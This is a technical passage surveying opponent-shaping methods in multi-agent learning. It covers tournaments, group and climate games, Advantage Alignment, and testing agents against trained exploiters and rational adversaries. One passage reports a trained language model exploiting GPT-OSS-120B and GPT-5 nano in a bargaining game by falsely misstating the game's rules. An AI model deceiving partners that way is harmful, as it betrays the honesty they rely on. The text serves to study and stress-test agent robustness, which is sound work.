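Memory and a long horizon need not resolve the standoff. Suppose both players are going straight with 50 matches left. A player who holds out for one more match forgoes 1 point per round in that match, but gains 3 points per round in the remaining 49 if the opponent then gives way for good. A 1 in 147 chance that the opponent is about to give way is therefore enough to justify another match of crashes, and both players can reason this way.

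Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER crash because they trained only against naive learners, though they didn't retrain either method with other partners. In Chicken, both methods do worse against copies of themselves than any other entrant does, which fits this explanation. POLA-OM does almost as badly. It had no advance training, but its formula assumes a naive opponent, so the same mistake can come from a method's formula as well as from its training opponents.

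In Stag Hunt, unlike in Chicken, the same outcome is best for both players. M-FOS and SHAPER each earned 3.97 out of a possible 4 when they played each other. M-FOS came first in that tournament after coming last in Chicken. It had trained separately for each game, but against naive learners both times. This suggests that shapers can do well together when the same outcome is best for both, and that problems arise when each gains by getting the other to accept less.

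The prisoner's dilemma lies between these two games. Both players gain from mutual cooperation, but a shaper can also demand a larger share. If two shapers both do this, they may earn no more than they would from mutual defection.

Agents can have this problem without being greedy. Suppose two players must agree on a plan and earn nothing if they choose different ones. Plan A gives one player 5 and the other 2, while plan B gives each player 3. A designer who values the highest total will train an agent to insist on A, and a designer who values equality will train one to insist on B. Either agent does well with a copy of itself, but the two earn nothing together. Researchers in cooperative AI call this normative disagreement, meaning that the players are willing to cooperate but follow different standards for choosing among cooperative outcomes. Self-play can't detect it because both copies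 have the same standard.

DUOS played Chicken with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma and seldom gave way. It earned 2.92 with other DUOS agents but only 0.11 against M-FOS. Lee and colleagues also trained a version on Chicken itself, which learned to swerve when its opponent went straight. That version earned 0.98 against M-FOS and averaged 2.11 in the tournament without SHAPER, compared with 1.81 for the original.

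Yielding raised DUOS's score in the pairing and raised M-FOS's much more, to 3.87. M-FOS's tournament average rose from 1.60 to 2.31, and DUOS fell from first place to third even though its own score had improved. DUOS's exploitability rose from 0.02 to 0.89. A fixed M-FOS agent can't learn from a refusal to yield, so in this tournament refusing caused crashes and brought no benefit. Refusing might help if the people who train such agents saw the low scores and changed their methods.

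### What the exploiters added and how far to trust the ranking

Training against exploiters had its clearest effect in matching pennies. Exploitability in this game is how much more an exploiter earns against DUOS than a player tossing a coin would. It fell from 0.376 to 0.144 and improved in all ten runs. DUOS beat three of its six opponents before this training and all six afterwards. But matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so there is no cooperation to protect.

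In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability fell only from 0.106 to 0.078. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.114 to +0.057, so Lee and colleagues can't rule out that the training made no difference or made things slightly worse. DUOS's tournament score rose by 0.02, which could also be due to chance. Training against the exploiters therefore contributed little to its first place in the prisoner's dilemma.

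DUOS also did less well in the Coin Game, where it came third of five. Its rule in that game could only shrink or reverse an ordinary learning step, and DUOS learned to leave the step almost unchanged. It was in effect an ordinary learner, so the result isn't evidence of shaping.

Lee and colleagues designed the method, chose the entrants and ran the tournament, so the ranking calls for some caution, even though they published every pairwise score and reported their failed checks. DUOS has the highest average score across all five games, at 0.815 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.713 for SHAPER. Only four entrants played all five games, and one of those was the naive learner.

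Lee and colleagues excluded two relevant competitors, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, because both failed their reproduction checks. Advantage Alignment is a shaping method that takes account of how an action benefits the other agents. None of Lee and colleagues' six attempts reproduced its published result in the prisoner's dilemma, but no code had been released for that experiment, so the fault may lie in their reconstruction of the method.

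Some of the methods that took part may have been weaker than their originals. SHAPER scored 2.97 in the prisoner's dilemma, just short of the 3.15 it needed to pass. Lee and colleagues had to rebuild COALA-PG without released code and couldn't reproduce its training with a mixed pool of opponents, so they entered a version trained only to shape naive learners. An agent with the mixed training would have been a more informative rival, because it would have prepared for more than one kind of opponent.

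The largest difficulty is that DUOS differs from its rivals in both its learning method and its training pool. It trained against copies of itself, fixed strategies and exploiters, whereas M-FOS and SHAPER trained only against naive learners. The tournament left out the version of M-FOS trained in self-play, so we can't tell how much of DUOS's lead comes from its update rule. Training M-FOS and SHAPER on the DUOS pool and rerunning the same pairings would separate the effect of the learning method from that of the training pool.

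### From pairs to groups

A shaper can reward or punish a single opponent directly, but in a larger group it often has a single move that affects everyone, so punishing a defector also hurts the cooperators. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended SHAPER to groups of three to five players and tested it in four games.

In their group prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating, but each player who cooperates adds 2 points to every other player's payoff. In a group of five, a player who cooperates therefore gives up 1 point and gives the others 8 in total.

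The gain to the group grows with its size, but reciprocity becomes harder to use. Suppose a shaper cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the other players who cooperated in the previous round. By cooperating, a learner then raises that probability by 1/(N − 1) in a group of N, which is worth 2/(N − 1) points to the learner. In a pair, the learner gives up 1 point to cooperate and gets 2 back. In a group of three it only breaks even, and in a group of five it gets back half a point. One such shaper can't make cooperation worthwhile for a learner in a group of five, but three could, because together they would return at least 1.5 points.

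The experiments began with a single shaper among naive learners. SHAPER raised total welfare more than LOLA did in most of the games, but both methods' advantage over naive learning shrank as groups grew. SHAPER also exploited the other players in every three-player game, so a rise in total welfare is again weak evidence of how the players share it.

Souly and colleagues then varied the number of shapers. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when shapers made up about a third of the group. It fell once they were the majority, because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. The reciprocity calculation would allow the opposite, so the decline probably reflects the behavior the shapers learned to elicit from the others, not a lack of power to support cooperation. "About a third" is a coarse estimate, since it means one shaper in a group of three and one or two in a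 group of five.

Snowdrift gave a different result. In this game, the players are stuck behind snow, and everyone benefits if at least one of them shovels. Welfare rose with the number of shapers, because they became better at getting a naive learner to shovel. Only one player has to shovel, so several shapers can refuse and the road still gets cleared, though the naive learner bears the burden of clearing it.

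More shapers brought no general improvement in the group Stag Hunt or in the tragedy of the commons, where a shared benefit requires enough players to pay a cost. The payoffs in this Stag Hunt help explain why. A successful hunt gives every player 6 × (number of hunters)/(number of players), and each hunter pays 3. If all five players hunt, each earns 3, but a player who stays behind while the other four hunt earns 4.8. In the two-player version, nobody could gain by leaving a successful hunt, but here each player would prefer that the others hunt without it. The shapers therefore have to settle who takes the worse role, much as in Chicken.

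Two shapers managed this in groups of three, with one cooperating and the other defecting. But they had evolved together and never played with shapers from other groups, so they could learn a division of roles that depended on having the same partner. Two shapers from different groups might both have learned to stay behind. Souly and colleagues' experiment measures how welfare changes with the number of shapers, but it doesn't test whether those shapers could cooperate with partners they had not evolved with.

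Group size also isn't a simple measure of difficulty. In the tragedy of the commons, both the four-player and the five-player versions needed three cooperators. If everyone chooses at random, a group of five reaches that number half the time, but a group of four only 31% of the time. The larger group is more likely to reach the good outcome by chance while learning. A test that varies the number of players should also report how many of them have to cooperate.

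### Shaping in a climate simulation

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a larger group problem. The simulation, InvestESG, normally has five companies and three investors. The companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and the investors decide which companies to fund. Extreme weather reduces the companies' capital, so one company's spending also protects the others.

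With its original settings, the simulation didn't behave like a social dilemma, because investors with almost no interest in their own profits produced much the same outcome as selfish ones. Duque and colleagues made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective, and incentives then affected the outcome. The results apply only to this modified simulation and don't show how real companies would respond.

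Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, including those given an added reward for supporting climate protection. They reduced the final risk to 0.48, the lowest the simulation allows, while spending less on protection than the PPO agents and spreading investment more evenly among companies. They did better because they spent at the right times and shared the cost, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the difficulty is getting selfish learners to contribute at all.

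Training PPO agents to maximise the group's total reward worked with up to two companies and two investors but failed in larger groups, probably because it was harder to learn how each agent's action had affected the total. Advantage Alignment still found a good solution with up to ten agents.

Duque and colleagues attribute part of this success to a bias early in training. An agent's estimate of its future reward lags behind its improving policy, so its results keep exceeding the estimate. When they do, Advantage Alignment gives more weight to actions that benefit the others. This pushes the agents towards cooperation at first and fades as the estimates catch up. The effect is useful when all the agents learn together, but a company that arrived after training would have missed that period.

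The training also made the group unusually uniform, because all the companies shared one set of network weights and all the investors shared another. The PPO agents in the main comparison didn't share weights, because sharing made their results worse. The main results come entirely from agents that trained together, so they show that shaping can scale to ten agents, but not whether the cooperation would last if an outside company or investor joined.

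An evaluator could test this by replacing one of the five trained companies with a company from a separate training run, and then with one that never spends on protection. The evaluator would record the newcomer's wealth and the wealth and spending of the other four. If the four keep spending on protection while the newcomer grows richer than they do, the newcomer can exploit their cooperation. If they stop spending and the risk rises for everyone, they have avoided exploitation but lost the shared benefit.

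## Testing against an opponent trained to exploit the policy

An opponent trained to exploit the policy searches for its weaknesses, while a tournament reveals only those that an entrant happens to exploit. If even the trained opponent ends up cooperating, other self-interested opponents probably have little to gain from defecting.

### Running the test

The evaluator freezes the agent and trains a new learner to maximize its own reward against it. If the agent is a learning rule, the evaluator fixes the rule but lets it keep updating its policy, as Lee and colleagues did when they trained exploiters against DUOS. The evaluator repeats the training with several random seeds and training budgets, then compares both players' returns with the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is 3 here.

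| Exploiter's return | Agent's return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Below 3 | Defecting pays, and the agent doesn't deter it |
| About 3 | About 3 | Cooperating is the best reply the search found |
| Between 1 and 3 | Above 3 | The agent extorts, and accepting a smaller share is the best reply found |
| About 1 | About 1 | The agent doesn't reward cooperation, or the exploiter never discovered that it does |

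Recording only the exploiter's return would make an extortionate agent look safe, because its exploiter earns less than 3.

A policy may still be exploitable even if an opponent trained to exploit it fails. That opponent's return is a lower bound on what the best reply would earn, and more training might raise it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to exploit two larger ones in a bargaining game. The small model began to profit from GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps and from GPT-5 nano after about 150, so a test that stopped at 100 steps would have missed that GPT-5 nano could be exploited.

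The evaluator can check the search by running it on strategies whose best reply is known. For example, the exploiter should score 5 against always-cooperate. If it doesn't, its failure against the real agent is little evidence that the agent is hard to exploit. The evaluator should also report the best exploiter's score as well as the average, since the agent may have a weakness that shows up in only one run in eight. Replaying the best exploiter in new games, without further training, would show whether its high score was luck.

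The best reply to a memory-one policy can be found without a search. In a game with a constant chance of ending after each round, this reply can be deterministic and depend only on the previous round. It then consists of one fixed move for the opening and one for each of the four possible outcomes of a round, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 candidates to evaluate exactly.

### The best reply to tit-for-tat

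For tit-for-tat, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let g be the discount factor, so that each round counts g times as much as the one before. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − g turns it into an average per round. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the exploiter's last one, so there are just three replies to compare:

- Always cooperating earns 3.
- Always defecting earns 5 once and then 1 for ever, which averages 5(1 − g) + g = 5 − 4g.
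- Alternating, starting with defection, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which averages 5(1 − g)/(1 − g²) = 5/(1 + g).

The best reply to tit-for-tat is to always defect when g is below 1/4, to alternate when g is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to cooperate when g is 2/3 or higher. Cooperating does at least as well as always defecting once g reaches 1/2, so an evaluator who tried only always-defect would wrongly conclude that tit-for-tat sustains cooperation at g = 0.6, where alternating does better, earning 3.125.

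A discount factor of 2/3 is equivalent to a one-in-three chance of the game ending after each round, so the game lasts three rounds on average. At a discount factor of 0.95, or 20 rounds on average, alternating earns 2.56 and always defecting earns 1.2. The exploiter has to train with the discount factor of the game being tested, because an exploiter that discounts future rewards too heavily will defect against tit-for-tat even when cooperating would earn it more.

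The threshold also depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs used by Foerster and colleagues, cooperating is a best reply when g is at least 1/2, because the exploited player loses more, which makes alternating less attractive.

In a game known to last 20 rounds, the exploiter averages 3.1 per round by defecting in the last one, and tit-for-tat's average falls from 3 to 2.85. An evaluator should either hide the game's length or allow for this small gain, which an exploiter can get against any agent that cooperates in the last round.

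### When a fixed defector misses the weakness

LOLA and POLA predict one or a few of the opponent's learning steps. An exploiter takes thousands of steps and can arrive at behaviour that such a short prediction does not cover. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues showed this in *Best Response Shaping* (2024), using trained POLA agents in the Coin Game. Their exploiter used Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, it simulated many continuations of the game against the frozen agent and chose the move that led to its own highest return.

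The table compares POLA with the paper's own method, Best Response Shaping (BRS). For reference, an agent that always cooperates earns 0.34 with a copy of itself and −0.31 against a player that always goes for the nearest coin.

| Agent | Return against always-defect | Return with a copy | What the tree search did |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLA | −0.03 | 0.23 | Defected at times and earned more than by always cooperating |
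| BRS | −0.11 | 0.33 | Cooperated throughout |

POLA is safer than BRS against the fixed defector, but BRS is safer against the tree search. POLA seems to lose little to a defector partly because it often defects anyway, rather than because it retaliates well. In games between the two methods, POLA opened cooperatively only 56% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for BRS. When POLA defected on a cooperating BRS agent, BRS defected next in 798 of 950 cases. POLA did so in only 22 of 72 cases when the roles were reversed.

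The POLA average also combines two kinds of agent. Two of the six training runs produced agents that exploited others and couldn't cooperate with their own copies. The other four cooperated more, but the tree search and other POLA agents exploited them. Full cooperation was not the best reply that the search found in any of the six runs.

BRS gets its result by training the agent against an approximate best response from the start. A second network, the detective, learns to maximize its return against whichever agent it faces. Its input includes information about the agent's policy, which comes from simulations. For each move open to the detective, a simulation plays the next few steps between the agent and a random opponent and records the detective's return. The returns indicate, for instance, whether the agent will retaliate if the detective takes its coin now.

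The agent then trains against the detective. Because the detective's choices depend on the agent's policy, the agent's gradient has an extra term for how changing that policy would change the detective's moves. If retaliating more would lead the detective to cooperate, training makes the agent retaliate more. The detective is needed only during training.

The method can also teach extortion, since a selfish agent does best by demanding as much as a best-responding opponent will accept. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore also trained the agent against a copy of itself. Their six-round, undiscounted version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why this helps. It uses the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues: 0 for defecting on a cooperator, −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating with a defector. Without the extra training, the agent learned a "cynical"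 tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

The best reply to either form of tit-for-tat is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last. The agent's total returns, calculated by hand, are as follows.

| Agent's policy | Against its best reply | With its own copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −8 | −6 | −14 |
| Cynical tit-for-tat | −7 | −12 | −19 |

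The cynical version gains a point from a best responder by exploiting it in the opening round. When it plays a copy of itself, both players defect in the opening round and then repeat each other's defection to the end. Adding the self-play return makes ordinary tit-for-tat the better choice, and the full method learned tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, BRS without self-play likewise exploited both the tree search and unconditional cooperators, and failed to cooperate with itself.

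The test favours BRS over methods trained for other purposes, because the test opponent was an approximate best responder, like the one BRS trained against. Aghajohari and colleagues used only three BRS training runs, and BRS handles only two players. No policy does best against every opponent, and BRS scored 0.08 lower than POLA against the constant defector.

### How Advantage Alignment works

BRS needs a second network to act as the exploiter, whereas Advantage Alignment is meant to produce similar reciprocity by changing only how the agent learns from each of its moves. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) starts from LOQA's assumption about how an opponent chooses its actions, but multiplies the action values by a weight β, which sets how strongly the opponent favours higher-valued actions.

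The method works with advantages. The advantage of a move is how much more it earns than the player would expect to earn in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes moves with positive advantages more likely. Let A¹ and A² be the two players' advantages, and let γ be the discount factor used in training. In round t, Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage with

A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ<ₜ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

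A¹ₜ, the ordinary term, measures how good the current round is for the agent. The sum in brackets shows whether earlier rounds went better or worse for the agent than expected, with recent rounds counting most. A²ₜ measures how good the current round is for the opponent. β is the weight on the shaping term.

A numerical example shows how this produces reciprocity. Let β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that cooperating now leaves the agent 0.5 worse off and the opponent 1 better off. If the opponent has just defected and the agent's advantage in that round was −2, the shaping term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (0.9 × −2) × 1 = −0.81. Adding the agent's own −0.5 gives −1.31, so cooperating becomes less likely. If the previous round's advantage was +2 instead, the shaping term is +0.81 and the total is +0.31, so cooperating becomes more likely even though it leaves the agent worse off immediately.

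The formula includes the past because the opponent's earlier moves depend on what it expects to follow from them. If one of those moves helped the agent, the agent benefits from making it worth more to the opponent, which it can do by treating the opponent well afterwards. If the move was harmful, the agent can make it worth less by treating the opponent badly.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has almost the same form as Advantage Alignment's. The difference is that LOQA multiplies each past advantage by one minus the predicted probability of the opponent's move, so a move predicted with 90% probability counts for only a tenth as much. Advantage Alignment avoids differentiating through the opponent's learning, so it fits into standard algorithms such as PPO.

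Duque and colleagues also prove that the method leaves Nash equilibria unchanged. At an equilibrium, every move a player actually makes has an advantage of zero, so the shaping term is zero too. Permanent mutual defection is such an equilibrium, and the method does nothing to move agents out of it, so they have to learn reciprocity before they reach it.

With more than two players, the version that Duque and colleagues used in their climate simulation adds one shaping term for each other player. Every term contains the same sum of the agent's own past gains and losses, whichever player caused them. After one player exploits the agent, the agent therefore becomes less inclined to help any player, and the formula alone can't direct punishment at the one responsible.

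In the original experiments, Advantage Alignment learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in a 16-round prisoner's dilemma. A harder test put five copies of the trained agent and two greedy harvesters in a game where apples stop growing back if the players pick too many. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 and no other method exceeded 0.94. But the 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, and the greedy harvesters had not trained against the agent they faced.

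### Testing language models in three games

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and ran the missing exploiter test. They used three two-player games of ten rounds each:

- The iterated prisoner's dilemma has Axelrod's payoffs. The prompt calls the moves A and B and doesn't name the game, so that a model can't simply recall the standard advice.
- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, both players know all the values, and they value at least one kind differently. They state at the same time how much they want, and if the claims exceed the supply, each gets a share in proportion to its claim.
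- Trust-and-Split uses the same rule to divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The winning hand makes a coin worth 10 to its holder, and the losing hand makes it worth 1. Each player sends one message before claiming coins, and the game reveals both hands and both claims afterwards.

In the bargaining games, cooperating means letting the player who values an item more have it. In Trust-and-Split, this earns the pair 100 points a round, an average of 50 each. If both players claim everything, each gets five coins and the average drops to 27.5. In Split No-Comm, players average 127.5 points when they cooperate and 82.5 when both claim everything.

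Piche and colleagues first trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each to maximise its own reward. All of them became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated somewhat at first, then stopped. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly and then claim every coin. A cooperative disposition from earlier training was therefore not enough to keep them cooperating.

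They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, using eight random seeds. Training requires both players' rewards, but the finished model has only the information an ordinary player would have. The table gives average points per round. In Split No-Comm, the cooperator and the defector follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they are trained models, with the cooperator rewarded for the pair's total return and the defector for its own.

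| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and a cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and a defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| A cooperator and a defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Advantage Alignment loses far less against defectors than an unconditional cooperator does, and it scores close to what two defectors get against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates with a copy of itself and with an opponent that always cooperates, and it loses only the first round to one that always defects. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but not robust cooperation in the bargaining games.

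The averages include failed runs. Two of the eight seeds in each bargaining game ended at the greedy payoff, and one seed in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate text and those computed during training. The model's language drifted, and it often broke the required format. If the two failed runs in each bargaining game earned exactly the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 119 against copies of themselves in Split No-Comm and about 46 in Trust-and-Split, much closer to full cooperation.

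The same correction helps explain the exploitation of cooperators. Suppose the two failed agents treated cooperators just as the defectors did. In Trust-and-Split, the other six would then have earned about 43 and their partners about 44, so the failed runs could account for all the apparent exploitation. In Split No-Comm, the six would still have earned about 131 to the cooperator's 114, so successful agents probably did learn to take some advantage of partners who never retaliate in that game.

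Each self-play match paired copies from the same training run, so private conventions may have raised the scores, especially in Trust-and-Split, where the players exchange messages.

### What the exploiters found

A Qwen-2.5-7B model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split by training on its own reward. On average over three seeds, its return rose as GPT-OSS-120B's fell. It used tactics such as misstating the rules, sometimes claiming when it held scissors against rock that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in one published exchange it spent its reasoning on arithmetic without considering that the claim might be false. GPT-5 nano also accepted such claims, though that experiment used only one seed because access to the model was expensive. Both models ran at low reasoning effort. The results do not show how they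 would do with more reasoning or how newer models would do.

The exploiter's success is a useful control because it shows that the training procedure can find and exploit a weakness. Piche and colleagues trained fresh learners against frozen Advantage Alignment agents. The learners were free to look for a better strategy, but they couldn't gain an advantage and learned to cooperate, so cooperation survived in this experiment.

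The result is an average over eight seeds, so one learner could still have found a partial exploit. Piche and colleagues don't claim a worst-case guarantee, which they note is hard even to define outside zero-sum games. A larger model, a longer search or a learner that had already discovered how to misstate the rules would be a stronger test. The learner that exploited GPT-OSS-120B would be a good starting point for the last of these.

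The training procedure may not work on other models either. With the settings chosen for Qwen, all three attempts to train Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split failed. After about 400 steps, its choices became increasingly random and its outputs malformed. Piche and colleagues didn't tune the settings for Olmo3, so the failure may be due more to those settings than to Advantage Alignment.

### Which parts of the training mattered

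The training combined Advantage Alignment with a buffer of past agents and a group baseline. In half of the games, the model played against an earlier version of itself from the buffer instead of the current one, which makes the buffer a simple form of mixed training pool. For the group baseline, the experimenters played several complete games with the same random events, such as the same hands, and compared each game's return with the average of the others. This separated the effect of the model's choices from luck.

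Piche and colleagues removed each component in turn and ran every reduced version with three seeds. The table gives the average reward.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the shaping term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

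Only the shaping term was necessary in every game. Without it, the agents turned greedy even though they still trained against past versions of themselves. Removing the buffer made agents greedy in Split No-Comm, where the reward fell from 111 to 83, but had no clear effect in Trust-and-Split. The group baseline mattered in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and messages make returns noisy, but could not matter in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no random events.

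Other experiments also give mixed results on the buffer of past agents. Aghajohari and colleagues found that BRS performed nearly as well without it in the Coin Game, although results varied more between runs. Past agents probably help most when the current agent and its copy would otherwise converge on a single way of playing.

These scores measure cooperation between the agents in training. Nobody trained exploiters against the reduced versions, so we can't tell which component makes the finished agent hard to exploit. In Trust-and-Split, for example, agents trained with and without the buffer cooperated equally well with agents of their own type, but one might be easier to deceive. Training the same exploiter against both would show whether the buffer adds protection that self-play scores don't measure.

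Piche and colleagues set β, the strength of the shaping term, to 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split, each time choosing the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greedy play. If β is too large, agents can learn to make both players worse off. They can increase the shaping term by doing badly themselves, because a negative history multiplied by harm to the opponent gives a positive number.

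### Keeping the adversary from sabotaging itself

An exploiter is trained to maximise its own return, so it may miss partners with whom the agent does badly for other reasons. Training an adversary to minimise the agent's return may be a more thorough search. In a zero-sum game, the two objectives are equivalent because the opponent gains whatever the agent loses. In other games, the adversary may reduce its own return in order to reduce the agent's.

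In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together for a shared reward, agents trained to do badly with each other stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve a dish. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. Any partner would fail with the dispenser blocked, so the result is not evidence about the agent being tested.

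Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best reply to at least one policy that a partner could have. Suppose the agent chooses A or B and its partner chooses C, D or E. Both earn 1 for A with C or B with D, 0 for A with D or B with C, and −1 whenever the partner chooses E. An adversary that only minimises the agent's return will always choose E, and the agent cannot avoid the loss.

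The rationality requirement rules out E, which is never a best reply. If the agent always plays A, the adversary can still choose D, since D is the best reply to a partner that plays B. The agent now has something to learn, because playing A and B equally often guarantees it an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

Their method, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces this requirement by giving the adversary a separate training partner called a manipulator. The adversary trains mainly with the manipulator, and only to increase its own reward. The manipulator, a shaper, steers the adversary towards a policy that does badly with the agent under test. The adversary also plays a small share of its training games with that agent, because otherwise the manipulator could succeed just by leaving the adversary unprepared for the agent's behaviour.

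In one Overcooked kitchen, the method found an adversary that reduced a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6. The agent had learned to expect its partner to pass it clockwise, while the adversary moved anticlockwise. Neither direction is better, but because the two differed, each cook waited for the other to get out of the way. Self-play could not have found this fault, because the agent and its copy always move in the same direction.

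A second experiment shows how much the result can depend on the adversary's training objective. Two players collect red or green coins without seeing where the other is, and they score when they meet and play coins of the same colour. Lauffer and colleagues compared three attacks on frozen agents. The first minimised the agent's return without requiring the adversary to be rational, and the second added that requirement. The last kept the requirement but maximised regret, rewarding the adversary for doing well with a third player and badly with the agent.

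| How the agent trained | Return in training | Unrestricted attack | Rational attack | Rational attack on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary that maximises regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted attacker reduced every agent's score to zero by not collecting coins, so this test couldn't distinguish robust agents from fragile ones. The rational attack on the agent's return exposed almost no weakness in the self-play agent, but the rational attack on regret reduced its score to 0.16. Testing only with the attack on return would therefore have missed a serious weakness.

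The rationality requirement matters less in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Always-defect counts as rational because it is a best reply to itself, and it holds every agent to a return of 1 or less. An adversary that minimises the agent's return would therefore still choose it, which would reveal little about the agent. Regret is a more useful target there because it favours opponents that would cooperate with another player but don't cooperate with the agent, so it picks out cases where the agent missed a chance to cooperate.

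Rational Policy Gradient takes a lot of compute. In one application, adding manipulators made training about three times slower, and estimating their gradients took large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that its adversaries are rational. An evaluator can check this by freezing the manipulator and training a fresh learner against it. If the learner gets clearly more reward than the adversary, the adversary was not playing a best response to its manipulator, and its attack may still involve some self-sabotage.

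## What no cooperative strategy can guarantee

Better training can fix some of the weaknesses these tests expose, but no strategy can avoid those that follow from the game itself or from how the opponent learns. An evaluator who knows these limits won't fail an agent for missing an impossible target. Each limit depends on particular assumptions, and changing one of those assumptions often makes cooperation possible again.

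### Opponents that judge one move at a time

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by repeating the best single move in every round, with the opponent's moves unchanged. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Several standard algorithms achieve this whatever the opponent does.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best single move is always to defect. When the learner cooperates, it gives up 2 points if the opponent also cooperated (3 instead of 5) and 1 point if the opponent defected (0 instead of 1). Over a whole game, this gives

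regret = 2 × (rounds of mutual cooperation) + (rounds in which only the learner cooperated)

The number of rounds in which the learner cooperates therefore can't exceed its regret. If its regret over 10,000 rounds is 200, it cooperated in at most 2% of them, or 1% if the opponent cooperated in the same rounds. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it reaches 2,000 after a million rounds, and the 2% limit falls to 0.2%.

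This argument assumes nothing about the opponent, so no shaper can teach such a learner lasting cooperation. The shaper can't gain much from the learner either. It earns at most 1 per round when the learner defects, plus at most 4 extra points for each point of the learner's regret, so over those 10,000 rounds it could average no more than 1.08.

Ordinary regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it ignores the retaliation that constant defection would provoke. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout each have a regret of 2 a round, although neither could do better in a long game. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use tit-for-tat to make this point in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, and note that two players who keep ordinary regret low end up in mutual defection.

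For cooperation to last, the opponent must consider how its moves affect later rounds. It can do this by learning conditional strategies, such as memory-one policies, and judging them by their return over a whole match. Even a learner that only compares always cooperating with always defecting over a 20-round match against tit-for-tat will find that cooperation earns an average of 3 per round and defection 1.2.

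Most of the naive learners in shaping experiments learn from returns over many rounds, so the theorem doesn't contradict the cooperation they reached. It would apply to a neural network whose training guaranteed low regret over single moves, but ordinary policy-gradient methods, including PPO, don't guarantee this. For example, the experimenters measured a regret of at least 0.9 a round for the language model that ShapeLLM held to 0.10 a round.

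### What a shaper can extract from no-regret learners

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much a player can earn from such learners in games of any kind. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could earn by committing to a fixed mix of moves and letting the other player choose its best reply. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to any mix is to defect, so this value is 1.

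They proved that a player can earn nearly the Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner, and no more than that on average if the learner has only two moves. Their general assumptions exclude games in which one of the learner's moves is never worth playing, such as the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is never worthwhile. But the calculation above directly gives the same upper limit of 1.

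With three moves, some no-regret learners can lose more. Many common algorithms nearly always play the move with the highest total payoff so far, and Deng and colleagues built a game that exploits this. The table lists the shaper's payoff first and uses 0.01 for a small positive number in their example.

| Shaper's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
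| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

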